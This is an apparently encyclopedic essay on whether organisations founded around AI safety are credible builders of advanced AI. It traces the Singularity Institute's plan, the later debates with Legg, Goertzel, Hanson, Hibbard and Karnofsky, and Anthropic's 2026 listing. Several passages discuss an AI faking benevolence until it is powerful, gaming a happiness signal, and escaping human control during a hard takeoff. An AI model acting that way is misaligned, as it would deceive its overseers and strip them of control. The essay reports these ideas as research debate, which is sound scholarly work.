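# Whether organisations founded around AI safety goals are credible builders of advanced AI

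## The organisations in question and what credibility requires

Several organisations have set out to build very powerful artificial intelligence even though their founders thought the technology could be catastrophic. The founders believed they would build it more safely than others would. The Singularity Institute, DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence all fit this description, though some fit it better than others. People have argued since at least 2003 about whether such a founding aim is a reason to trust the builder.

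Two opposite answers appeared a day apart in November 2026. On the 18th, a coalition of academics and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The Center for AI Safety, a signatory, announced it under the heading *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). On the 19th, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke at the Nasdaq of an obsession with safety "built into Anthropic's DNA from the start", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

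Taken literally, both could be right. A company can be obsessed with safety and still be unsafe, just as a surgeon can be devoted to her patients and bad at surgery. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) that Amodei called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". So it helps to define what credibility requires before asking whether such a builder has it.

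### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A slightly stricter definition in TIME requires the system to do "practically any cognitive task a human can do". Superintelligence means a system far better than people at nearly all such work.

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. It keeps advancing, so a company that stops building soon falls behind.

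Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. The Singularity Institute was already analysing "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself, in 2001. Recursive self-improvement is now also a political issue. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters demanded a ban on the practice outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day of the company's listing. The worry is that if each generation of systems builds the next, people have less time to notice a mistake before later generations inherit it.

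A safety framework is a set of rules that an AI company writes for itself and publishes. The rules cover which dangers the company tests its models for and what it will do if a model shows them. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Five foundings

By its own account, the Singularity Institute was founded in 2000 by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its tax forms through 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute therefore planned to build advanced AI as well as study it. When it gained charitable status in 2001, Yudkowsky announced that its long-term purpose was to design and teach the system that "becomes the first transhuman Artificial Intelligence", as quoted in the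 Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky used "Friendly" as a technical term for AI systems that benefit people and do not harm them, once those systems are advanced enough to make plans in the real world. The definition had to hold however far a system surpassed human ability, so he ruled out any method that depended on the AI staying limited in intelligence or believing something false. Such methods might work for a while but would then fail completely. He wrote that "the future of humanity" was at stake. His views were still changing, and the Timelines Wiki dates his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to sometime between 2000 and 2003. The institute never built its seed AI. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders now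 call for an international halt to work on smarter-than-human systems.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, as Hassabis recalled in a post for DeepMind (2019). For DeepMind, the evidence of a safety aim comes from what the founders said in interviews and to biographers. Legg told TIME that he would often bring up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted, because many of them found the subject "completely bonkers". In a 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Asked how likely human extinction was within a year of something like human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said he thought nobody had a good estimate. Hassabis hoped to manage the danger by getting the best developers onto a single team, according to a LessWrong book review of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind.

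OpenAI followed on 11 December 2015, as a non-profit with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who signed it, also wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". They wanted a leading institution in place that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

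The word "safely" has since disappeared from a sentence in that announcement. In the copy that Conn posted for the Future of Life Institute the same day, *OpenAI Announced* (2015), OpenAI wants AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the following day, has the same wording. On OpenAI's site, the sentence now ends at "as possible". OpenAI may simply have tidied an awkward phrase, and the change proves little about conduct, but anyone who offers a founding document as evidence should look for a copy from the time.

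Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. Its seven founders, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, had all worked at OpenAI. Former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Some added that Altman and Dario Amodei had also fallen out personally. The company's first public statement was milder and did not mention catastrophe. In it, Anthropic (2021) described itself as "an AI safety and research company" and announced $124 million to make large AI systems more reliable, easier to steer and easier to interpret. Dario Amodei said the goal was to make research advances that would let the company build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and deploy them for people's benefit.

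Sutskever, a former research director of OpenAI, announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, an OpenAI colleague, and Daniel Gross, formerly of Apple (Fortune, 2024). Its founding statement is the plainest in the group about its aim. It commits the company to "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and to advancing capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead".

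Here, a safety-founded organisation is one whose founders gave making advanced AI safe as a main reason for its existence, whatever it did later. The Singularity Institute and Safe Superintelligence qualify based on their founding statements. Anthropic qualifies based on how it describes itself and on its founders' reasons for leaving OpenAI. OpenAI fits less well because its founding announcement is mostly about broad benefit and mentions the danger in only a sentence or two. DeepMind qualifies only if one accepts its founders' statements in place of a charter.

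The later groups also grew out of the earlier ones. According to the book review, Musk and Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board and heard its plans before becoming early backers of its rival OpenAI, and Hassabis felt double-crossed. Two of Safe Superintelligence's three founders came from OpenAI, as did Anthropic's founders, who decided they could not rely on OpenAI and responded by starting another organisation founded around safety.

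### Three questions inside one word

To call a builder of advanced AI credible is to answer three separate questions at once.

- **Competence:** is the group able to make the system safe?
- **Commitment:** will it act on its stated aims when doing so is costly?
- **Checkability:** can outsiders find out whether it is competent and committed?

To keep a safety promise, a company needs both commitment and competence. Suppose a company promises to hold back any model that could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Its staff mean it, and they would accept a year's lost sales. But they lack the competence to design a good test, so a dangerous model passes and they release it in good faith. Now suppose the test is excellent and the model fails it, in the same week that a rival releases a strong product. The managers' commitment weakens under the competitive pressure, and they decide that the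 result is ambiguous and release the model anyway.

Checkability differs from the other requirements because a company can be safe without it. Suppose a company has a good test and managers who really would wait. If outsiders see only its press releases, they cannot tell it from a company whose managers would give in, at least not before the damage is done. The company may well be safe, but outsiders, including the public that bears the risk, have little reason to believe so.

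A founding concern about safety guarantees none of the three. It is some evidence of commitment at the time of founding, but weaker evidence of competence, since nobody has yet shown how to make a superintelligence safe and a sincere person can be wrong about whether a method works. It is hardly any evidence that outsiders can check on the organisation. The three are easy to confuse because people who worry about a danger have probably studied it and seem likely to mean what they say about it, and their openness about the risk makes them look candid in general.

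Commitment is also hard to judge because a promise is tested only when keeping it requires a sacrifice. In its first public statement, Anthropic said it expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term", and at that stage caution conflicted little with its business plan. At the Nasdaq in 2026, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. A sincere company and an insincere one could both have made that promise, and the difference between them would show in what they did when a delay was expensive.

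Anthropic's statements that week show how different the questions of commitment and competence can be. Amodei pledged commitment without qualification, but the company was far less sure of its competence. NPR reported that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus there could be no assurance "that the safeguards or access regimes we adopt will prove adequate". Companies have legal reasons to fill a prospectus with warnings, so this doesn't quite amount to an admission that the safeguards are inadequate. The warning is also consistent with Amodei's pledge, since a company can commit to trying without guaranteeing success.

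The founding texts also emphasise different questions. Yudkowsky's book is almost all about competence, meaning how to design a mind with good goals. OpenAI's non-profit form was a commitment device, since an organisation that owes nobody a return has less to lose by being careful. Safe Superintelligence made a similar claim when it described its work as "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". OpenAI went furthest towards letting outsiders check its work, by encouraging its researchers to publish papers and code, but a builder can stop publishing whenever it chooses. None of the announcements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence gave any outside body the power to inspect the work or stop it. Safe Superintelligence also did not explain how to measure whether safety was "ahead".

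That leaves two sources of evidence about a builder. One is self-assessment, the builder's own judgement that its system or conduct is safe enough. The other is outside review by people it neither employs nor controls. A safety framework is mostly a structure for self-assessment, unless it gives outsiders access or a say in decisions.

### The positions and where they part

In its early years, the Singularity Institute held that people who understood the danger should build the first superhuman AI themselves. Hassabis's hope for a single team of the best developers is a related idea.

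Anthropic holds that careful companies should be at the frontier. Amodei has written that not building the technology leaves it to authoritarian powers or forgoes its benefits, and that building it too fast is "reckless". He calls his company's course "a middle way". The company also hopes for what it calls a race to the top, in which a careful and successful firm makes its rivals compete on safety.

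Critics answer that a builder deserves no special trust for having a safety aim, and that the aim can make it more dangerous. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". This is one person's account of other people's opinions, but it shows how much people with similar fears disagree.

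An older objection concerns who should decide. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, argued that the Singularity Institute had failed to see how much safe AI depends on the political process. MIRI's current leaders go further and want nobody to build superhuman AI for now, however good the builder's intentions.

Much of this disagreement is about whether an organisation's commitment to its founding aims lasts once it has investors, customers and rivals. People also disagree about whether those who chose this work, and whose careers and often fortunes depend on it, can judge its safety. If they cannot, even a competent builder needs outside review.

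Credibility does not settle how these builders affect the race to develop advanced AI. A company could be capable, sincere and open to inspection and still leave the world worse off, if its success drew in money and competitors that would otherwise have stayed away. The judgement depends heavily on what the company is compared with. Anthropic's defenders compare it with less careful companies that would build the same systems anyway, while those who want a halt compare it with a world in which nobody builds them yet. Being more careful than OpenAI counts for much less in the second comparison.

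## The first case: those who understand the danger should build first

From 2001 to 2010, the Singularity Institute made its case for building superhuman AI in a book, several essays and many blog comments, most of them by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He and his colleagues never set it out as a single formal argument, but it rests on five premises.

1. Most goals that a superintelligent AI could have would be fatal to people. No malice is necessary. People need energy and other scarce resources to survive, and an AI might have its own uses for them, as Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) explained in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.
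2. A hard takeoff would leave no second try. A hard takeoff is a jump from roughly human to far superhuman AI that is too fast for people to correct mistakes on the way. The first AI that could do AI research as well as people might set one off, since there could by then be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it.
3. Safety must therefore be part of the design from the start. During a takeoff the AI might change its own code a million times, and no change may be catastrophic. So it has to want to keep its good goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill.
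4. Nobody can stop AI from arriving. As computers get cheaper, it comes within reach of more countries, then of smaller factions, and finally of a lone hacker in a basement.
5. A careful project can get there first. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky predicted that making an AI Friendly would take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the work, so a careless rival would save little time by skipping it.

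The conclusion is that the first group to build a self-improving AI should be one that has already solved Friendliness.

### From studying AI to building it

Someone who believes only that superhuman AI is deadly, sudden and hard to design safely has good reason to study the problem, but no reason yet to build anything, and might just as well campaign for a worldwide ban. The argument for building depends on the further claim that nobody can stop AI, because otherwise a ban would still be an option.

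Yudkowsky argued for that claim at length in 2001. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had written the year before that "we" must relinquish certain technologies, including AI. Yudkowsky answered that no such "we" existed. He wanted to see a test case, such as every country giving up its nuclear weapons, before he would believe that anyone could halt the progress of computing. He thought a partial ban would be worse than none because it would give the lead to whoever ignored it. He recommended picking the technology one likes and accelerating it. The institute wanted Friendly AI to come first, he wrote, "so we've launched a Friendly AI project". Nine years later, Yudkowsky and colleagues made the point more mildly, writing that the benefits of AI, and the advantage it would give to whoever had it, would make a restrictive treaty difficult to enforce.

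Even if AI is unstoppable, the institute didn't have to be the one to build it. It could have worked out the theory and persuaded the leading laboratories to use it, and it did try to win over other projects. The conclusion that "we" should build also depends on believing that the people who understand the danger can be the fastest.

### Trusting the brightest researchers

The institute's most explicit statement of whom to trust is in the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*. Arguing against regulation, Yudkowsky wrote that the main force for safety was that "the most advanced projects will have the brightest AI researchers", who were also the most likely to handle Friendliness well. He expected a committee or legislature to enforce whatever sounded plausible to it, probably a list of unbreakable rules like those in science fiction. He conceded that a review board could do some good if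 at least one leading project was less competent than the board, but he expected it to do more harm by imposing its ideas on all the others. In 2003, Hibbard objected to this confidence in researchers over politics.

He had a specific reason for linking brilliance to safety. He pictured the intelligence needed to create AI as a line far above human ability, sinking slowly as computers improve. Each AI project is a peak below the line, as high as its team is able. The first project to succeed is the one whose peak the line touches first, so the winner is by definition the most able team. In 2001 he thought that anyone who could build an AI on a Pentium III, a home computer chip of the time, would be vastly smarter than he was and, he hoped, would know far more about Friendliness.

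He expected this protection to wear off as computing power grew, because more computing power makes AI easier to build but doesn't make Friendliness easier. At some point a team could be clever enough to create an AI but not clever enough to make it safe. With a large surplus of computing power, developers could find a working AI through a brute-force search such as directed evolution, without designing it. Friendliness would then be harder to achieve and take longer. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects in that situation, but not a hundred. Today's leading systems come from enormous training runs, which resemble the brute-force case more than the case he was counting on.

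The argument covers commitment only briefly. Yudkowsky hoped that projects aiming for a hard takeoff would care more than others about Friendliness, but he gave little reason to expect it. He also thought that outsiders could not really check this, because an inspector could see whether a design had certain features but not whether the programmers had fooled themselves while building it. He did not believe that any law could both be verifiable in court and guarantee a Friendly AI.

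### Coherent extrapolated volition

If the institute had succeeded, a handful of programmers would have chosen the goals of the most powerful agent on Earth. To address this problem, Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a Friendly AI should aim at what he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

Yudkowsky introduced CEV with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Fred chooses box A, but his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Under CEV, the AI would predict what everyone alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be, and had developed these views in one another's company. It would act only where the predicted wishes agreed.

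Agreement depended on the strength and clarity of people's wishes as well as their number, so a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. It would take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI was to call a programmer or shut down. Yudkowsky was having second thoughts about the weighting rules before he finished the essay. He left them in but stressed that CEV was only a starting procedure, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace entirely.

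He wanted the programmers, whom he called "ordinary shmucks", to have no larger vote than anyone else. To test the idea, he asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were writing a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He would not want them to build in their own morality, so he would not build in his. If 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after the extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the rest. He still refused to add a bill of rights, because he expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

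The programmers could refuse to go ahead, however. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not", he wrote. They might appoint a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. If the judge said no, the programmers could try another definition of volition, up to three in all. Choosing among three options would give them 1.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 3) of influence over the future, which he considered acceptable.

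CEV is a serious answer to the fear that the builders would impose their own politics or religion, but it still leaves them with a good deal of power. Yudkowsky admitted that the programmers would choose the starting definition, that different definitions might lead to different permanent results, and that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". The programmers would also pick the Last Judge, and they would start the project without anyone else's agreement. When a reader objected that the AI would be a solution from outside humanity, Yudkowsky told her to assign the moral responsibility to the institute and its donors.

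Nor did CEV come with a method. Without a technical solution, he wrote, a designer's intentions "will be irrelevant to the outcome".

### Whether to wait

By then Yudkowsky had changed his mind about speed. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled realising in late 2002 that the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have been lethal. He had argued carefully for proceeding at full speed, and had told others that a project that delayed for safety would lose to one that did not. Now he saw that "even if you were the best project out of all available candidates", you could still get everyone killed. He decided that the only safe rule was not to proceed until he knew he could do so safely.

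This test is far stricter than being more careful than one's rivals, and it is hard to reconcile with the belief that someone will build AI regardless. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, made this point in the comments under the post. He understood the plan as solving Friendliness first and only then building a powerful AGI. He thought that people who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and that they would finish after someone else had built the first AGI.

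Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness was not a separate module to add to a design. Working on it meant doing AGI research while ruling out unstable designs. He said he had already solved a few basic problems that other AGI researchers wanted to skip, and that looked to him like "automatic killers". Legg objected that a small group attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods was even less likely to finish first, and so to affect the future at all. He would rather have a first AGI that would probably kill everyone than one that almost certainly would because its makers had never considered safety. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, answered that safety was such a small target that coming close would still mean failure.

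A commenter called Yvain asked how much Friendliness research a team must do before building at full speed has a better expected result than doing more research. The answer depends on how likely each team's AI is to be safe and how soon a rival might finish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful team's AI has a 10% chance of being safe if the team builds it now and 15% if it waits a year, and that a rival's AI has a 1% chance. If the rival has a 20% chance of finishing within the year, waiting gives a 12.2% chance of a safe AI (0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 1%), so the team should wait. If the rival's chance of finishing is 50%, waiting gives only 8%, so the team should build now. But if the careful team's AI would also have only a 1% chance of being safe today, the team loses nothing by waiting, however close the rival is.

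Yudkowsky and Nesov believed that everyone's chances were near zero. Legg believed that any attention to safety brought a worthwhile benefit. He was right about the race. Other groups, including DeepMind, went on to build the leading AI systems, and the institute built none. But that doesn't show whether being first with a half-understood design is better than not building, which was what they disagreed about.

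### Goertzel on provable safety

Ben Goertzel, another AGI builder, had held the title of director of research at the institute while it helped to fund OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. In October 2010 he set out his disagreements with the institute in an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity, but rejected what he called the "Scary Idea", the belief that AGI without a provably safe design would very probably do so. He complained that he had never seen a clear argument for it and had to reconstruct one himself. He found it reasonably plausible that a randomly chosen mind would be unfriendly, but doubted that human values were fragile or that a takeoff would come suddenly.

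Goertzel also doubted that safety could be proved. Any proof about a physical machine assumes some theory of physics, and physicists revise their theories. Nobody knows how to turn "Friendliness" into a goal precise enough to prove things about. And a very intelligent system running on realistic computing power will probably be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he considered closer to provably Friendly than anything the institute had published, but it would use far too much computing power to be practical. He dismissed CEV as "a great SF notion".

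The institute's own writings contain a partial reply, because the proof Yudkowsky had in mind was narrower than a guarantee of good results. He explained in the 2008 comments that it would show that a precisely stated goal held in the AI's initial state, provided the chip worked as specified. Yudkowsky and colleagues compared this to inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue, which could establish that the program was searching for winning positions, but not that it would beat Kasparov. This answers the worry about physics reasonably well, but does less to address the vagueness of the goal. For the latter problem, they suggested that an AI might learn human values by watching people and asking them questions. Goertzel also favoured learning through interaction, but thought such a process did not lend itself to guarantees.

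His alternative was to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics along with their intelligence. Humanity could then decide what to do next, including whether to pause. The institute's 2010 paper also contains an objection to this approach: an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough not to need to, so many designs would look safe at first. If so, an artificial toddler's good behaviour would be poor evidence of how its superhuman successor would behave. But this objection to experiments doesn't make proofs feasible, and if both sides are right about the other's method, no builder has one that works.

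### Hanson on small teams

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, questioned whether one team could get far enough ahead for its character to matter so much. His blog post "Friendly Teams" appeared in November 2008, and Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) reprinted it with Yudkowsky's reply in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones, and asked why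 a small team of AIs should be different.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's team could improve only a small part of what it depended on. If a group produces 1% of the progress it uses, making itself 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each fission sets off more than one further fission on average. Engelbart could not redesign Intel's chips or his colleagues' brains, whereas an AI that did its own research and rewrote its own code could use nearly every improvement to help make the next. A small lead would then matter a great deal, because fifty minutes is worth about a year to simulated researchers running at ten thousand times human speed.

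The disagreement is about how much progress an AI project can make on its own. If it must keep relying on the rest of the world, no builder gets a decisive lead and there is less need to find a trustworthy one. If Yudkowsky is right that it need not, it matters enormously who is first. But if takeoff is too fast for anyone to correct a careless builder, nobody could correct a careful builder's mistakes either.

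### How the programme ended

The institute had scaled back its plans by 2010. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that it was too small to do all the necessary research and aimed to "seed" research programmes. Goertzel reported that year that its researchers were not attempting any practical AGI work. In a review essay, *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) recalled that the institute's early supporters seemed to expect a breakthrough any day. He had often heard that Yudkowsky might be the only person alive smart enough to solve the problem. By 2015 the institute, now called MIRI, was hiring young mathematicians instead, and Goertzel judged that their theorems did not yet have any particular practical implications. He also accused Yudkowsky of elitism for thinking that it might be best for a small group to develop advanced AI in secret.

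MIRI dates its change of strategy to 2023. Malo Bourgon (2024), its new chief executive, announced it the following January in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. He wrote that research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI would now put policy and public communication ahead of research and seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated that it had grown more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about governments. That December, MIRI (2024) reported that it was setting up several new teams for this work. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states what they think would happen if anyone built superintelligence with present methods.

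MIRI still expects smarter-than-human AI to escape human control and cause extinction, and still holds that people must understand such systems before they build them. But it gave up the premises that had led it to build. In 2001 Yudkowsky saw no possible way to stop AI, and by 2024 stopping it was MIRI's main objective. He had also expected the brightest researchers to handle Friendliness. According to a footnote to Malo Bourgon's statement, Yudkowsky and Soares now think humanity should not attempt the problem at its current level of intelligence. They would first enhance human minds, for example by uploading them to computers, and leave the problem to the resulting smarter people.

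MIRI had no product, customers or investors to lose when it abandoned its founding plan, so its example is a poor guide to what a company would do. It is better evidence about competence, because after more than twenty years the group that had thought longest about building a Friendly AI no longer expected anyone to manage it in time. The change of mind about a ban is more tentative. Bourgon based it on policymakers and the public taking the risk much more seriously after ChatGPT, which he called only "a glimmer of hope". People who think a halt is as unlikely as Yudkowsky did in 2001 still have his reason to build, but they also have to show that they can build a Friendly AI, which MIRI could not do.

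## Early objections: who checks the experts, and are they competent?

Two outsiders objected to MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI long before its leaders gave up on it. In 2003 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued that researchers should not decide humanity's future without the public. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that MIRI's researchers were not capable of the task. Much of the later criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic repeats one of these objections.

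### Hibbard on who would set the values

Hibbard first challenged Yudkowsky's faith in the brightest researchers. "History vividly teaches the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals", he wrote. He also doubted that good intentions would count for much, even though individuals would have the breakthrough ideas and many of them would want AI to serve everyone. Wealthy organisations would hire these people, buy their work or simply read it, and governments might seize it. The most powerful AIs would run on "the $5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations" rather than a researcher's $5,000 desktop. Companies would make their AIs pursue profit, and governments would make theirs pursue political and military power. He argued that only a strong public movement could force the owners to protect everyone else, and that it would need a government agency to monitor developers.

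He also complained that the institute's design guidelines relied on terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously, so a company could define them to suit itself. The institute's full definition of friendliness had a similar gap, because an AI could apply it only once it was superintelligent and knew human minds in great detail. Until then, the programmers would choose the values that guided its learning.

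Yudkowsky (2003) answered the next day, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He admitted that the theory was incomplete and that this was alarming. But he thought Hibbard was worried about the wrong danger, because few people want to destroy the world and the problem was that someone might do it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could just as easily give it fair ones. Without that knowledge, they would cause a catastrophe whatever they intended, so people who fought over an AI's values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". To the concern about wealthy buyers, he replied that the institute was a non-profit and that he was "not for sale at any price".

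This reply assumes that nobody selfish will ever learn to control a powerful AI. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that a person who had learned to do so would use the skill for something "so small and mean". But this depends on the builders' character, which Hibbard said the public should not have to rely on. A company might well learn to make an AI that reliably serves its owner and stop there.

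Yudkowsky also listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, among them that officials could tell from a design whether it was safe. Hibbard denied most of them. He had never said that regulation would be simple, but officials already oversaw the safety of nuclear plants. He thought AI without such oversight was sure to be unsafe. He added that important algorithms had never stayed secret for long, so powerful organisations would get hold of the essential ones.

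### A draft regulation

On 26 May Yudkowsky asked Hibbard to "name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable" that would improve the chances of a good outcome if a government tried to enforce it. He said no advocate of regulation had yet met this challenge.

Hibbard proposed a rule three days later, warning that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement. Any learning machine above a certain speed would have to start with human happiness as its only value. Experts in human behaviour would train an algorithm to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. He guessed that the threshold might be 10^15 operations per second, 25 times the speed of the Japanese supercomputer he cited as an example of where AI would first appear. Harmless applications could be exempted on request.

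He offered two ways to enforce this. In the strict version, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build such machines. In the looser one, private projects could get a licence if they accepted inspectors on their design teams and convinced those inspectors that the design complied. In both, powerful chips would stop working in large clusters unless the owner had an inspection certificate, the police would recruit informers, and treaties would set up an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

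Yudkowsky objected to the choice of happiness as the AI's value. He argued that an AI could satisfy it by drugging people, or by replacing them with quintillions of tiny happy-looking mannequins, and that the design would appear to work until the AI was powerful enough to do this. Hibbard replied that a truly intelligent AI would learn to connect happiness with family, freedom, health and meaningful work. He said that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

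Hibbard's answer confuses an AI's understanding with its goals. An AI might know exactly what people mean by happiness and still pursue the signal its makers trained it to pursue. Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director, made this point to him nine years later in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). By then Hibbard accepted that other researchers had found problems with AIs that maximise a reward from their environment, and he was working on an alternative.

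Yudkowsky was therefore right about half of the draft. A 2003 law prescribing the goals of AI systems would probably have prescribed bad ones. His objection doesn't apply to the licences, inspectors and chip controls, because an inspector doesn't have to prescribe a design to refuse one that nobody has shown to be safe. He had a more general argument against those, that "Congress is not capable of understanding how little it knows". Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and wrote that everyone would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the institute.

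Yudkowsky was poorly placed to win that comparison, because only a few months earlier he had recognised that his own 1997 proposal would have been lethal. He too had failed to understand how little he knew, and no inspector would have stopped him if he had been able to build what he proposed.

### How the predictions turned out

Hibbard was right about who would own the most powerful systems. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he wrote that he could hardly imagine the institute beating rivals as well funded as Google, IBM, Microsoft, the Pentagon and the Japanese government. Google became one of the leaders. His figure of $5 billion now looks modest beside the $500 billion OpenAI data centre project that Mathews and Goldman (2025) described in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*. The same article mentions that the Chinese company DeepSeek already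 had a reasoning model similar to OpenAI's, which fits Hibbard's view that the important methods would spread.

His technical numbers are now out of date. He thought chips would stop improving at about 10^12 operations per second, and proposed selling anything faster only to inspected computing centres. A single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 simple operations per second, which was his limit for an entire learning machine. A government that had passed his rule would have had to rewrite it several times.

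He also predicted that if the institute did succeed, the American government would take over the project and threaten its staff with prison. There was a precedent in the case of George Davida, a computer scientist whose encryption work the government tried to suppress in 1977. The prediction was never tested because the institute never had an AI for the government to take over. He expected researchers worried about safety to sell their ideas or lose them. He did not foresee that some, including the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, would found wealthy organisations of their own, raising the money and buying the computers themselves.

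Yudkowsky feared that AI would be built by brute force, and it largely has been. This is consistent with Hibbard's forecast, because the organisations with the most computing power are the wealthy ones. Yudkowsky cared little about who built AI because he expected the builders' ignorance to kill everyone before their motives mattered. That reasoning is undermined by the fact that companies have for years sold systems that they only partly understand and that mostly do what customers ask. It is still disputed whether this will remain true of much more powerful systems.

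The two sides had partly swapped positions by 2012. Hibbard now thought slowing AI down was impossible, because businesses, armies and doctors all wanted it too much. Muehlhauser thought it was difficult but possible, perhaps by getting governments to treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction. He doubted that an educated public would decide wisely, though he conceded that experts might do no better. Hibbard still worried more about an AI that understood its wealthy masters' values perfectly and dominated everyone else on their behalf than about one that misunderstood human values. MIRI now campaigns for a treaty, and so accepts Hibbard's main point from 2003, that safe AI depends on politics.

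Advocates of regulation now have specific rules to offer, which answers the complaint that they had none. Even the companies write them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so many state laws. Hibbard had warned that powerful institutions would try to steer the technology in their own interest. A company may draft a law for good reasons, but legislators who can't write the rules themselves will find it hard to tell whether it has.

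### A design that 100 experts have checked

Karnofsky's objection to the Singularity Institute would apply even if everyone agreed to let it proceed. Donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute, and Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend it.

Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the institute had created a superhuman AI and had a formal argument that its goals were Friendly. In this scenario, the institute believes the argument is airtight, 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked it, and the institute then switches the AI on. Karnofsky put the probability at more than 90% that the result would be a disaster as bad as if nobody had tried to make the AI Friendly.

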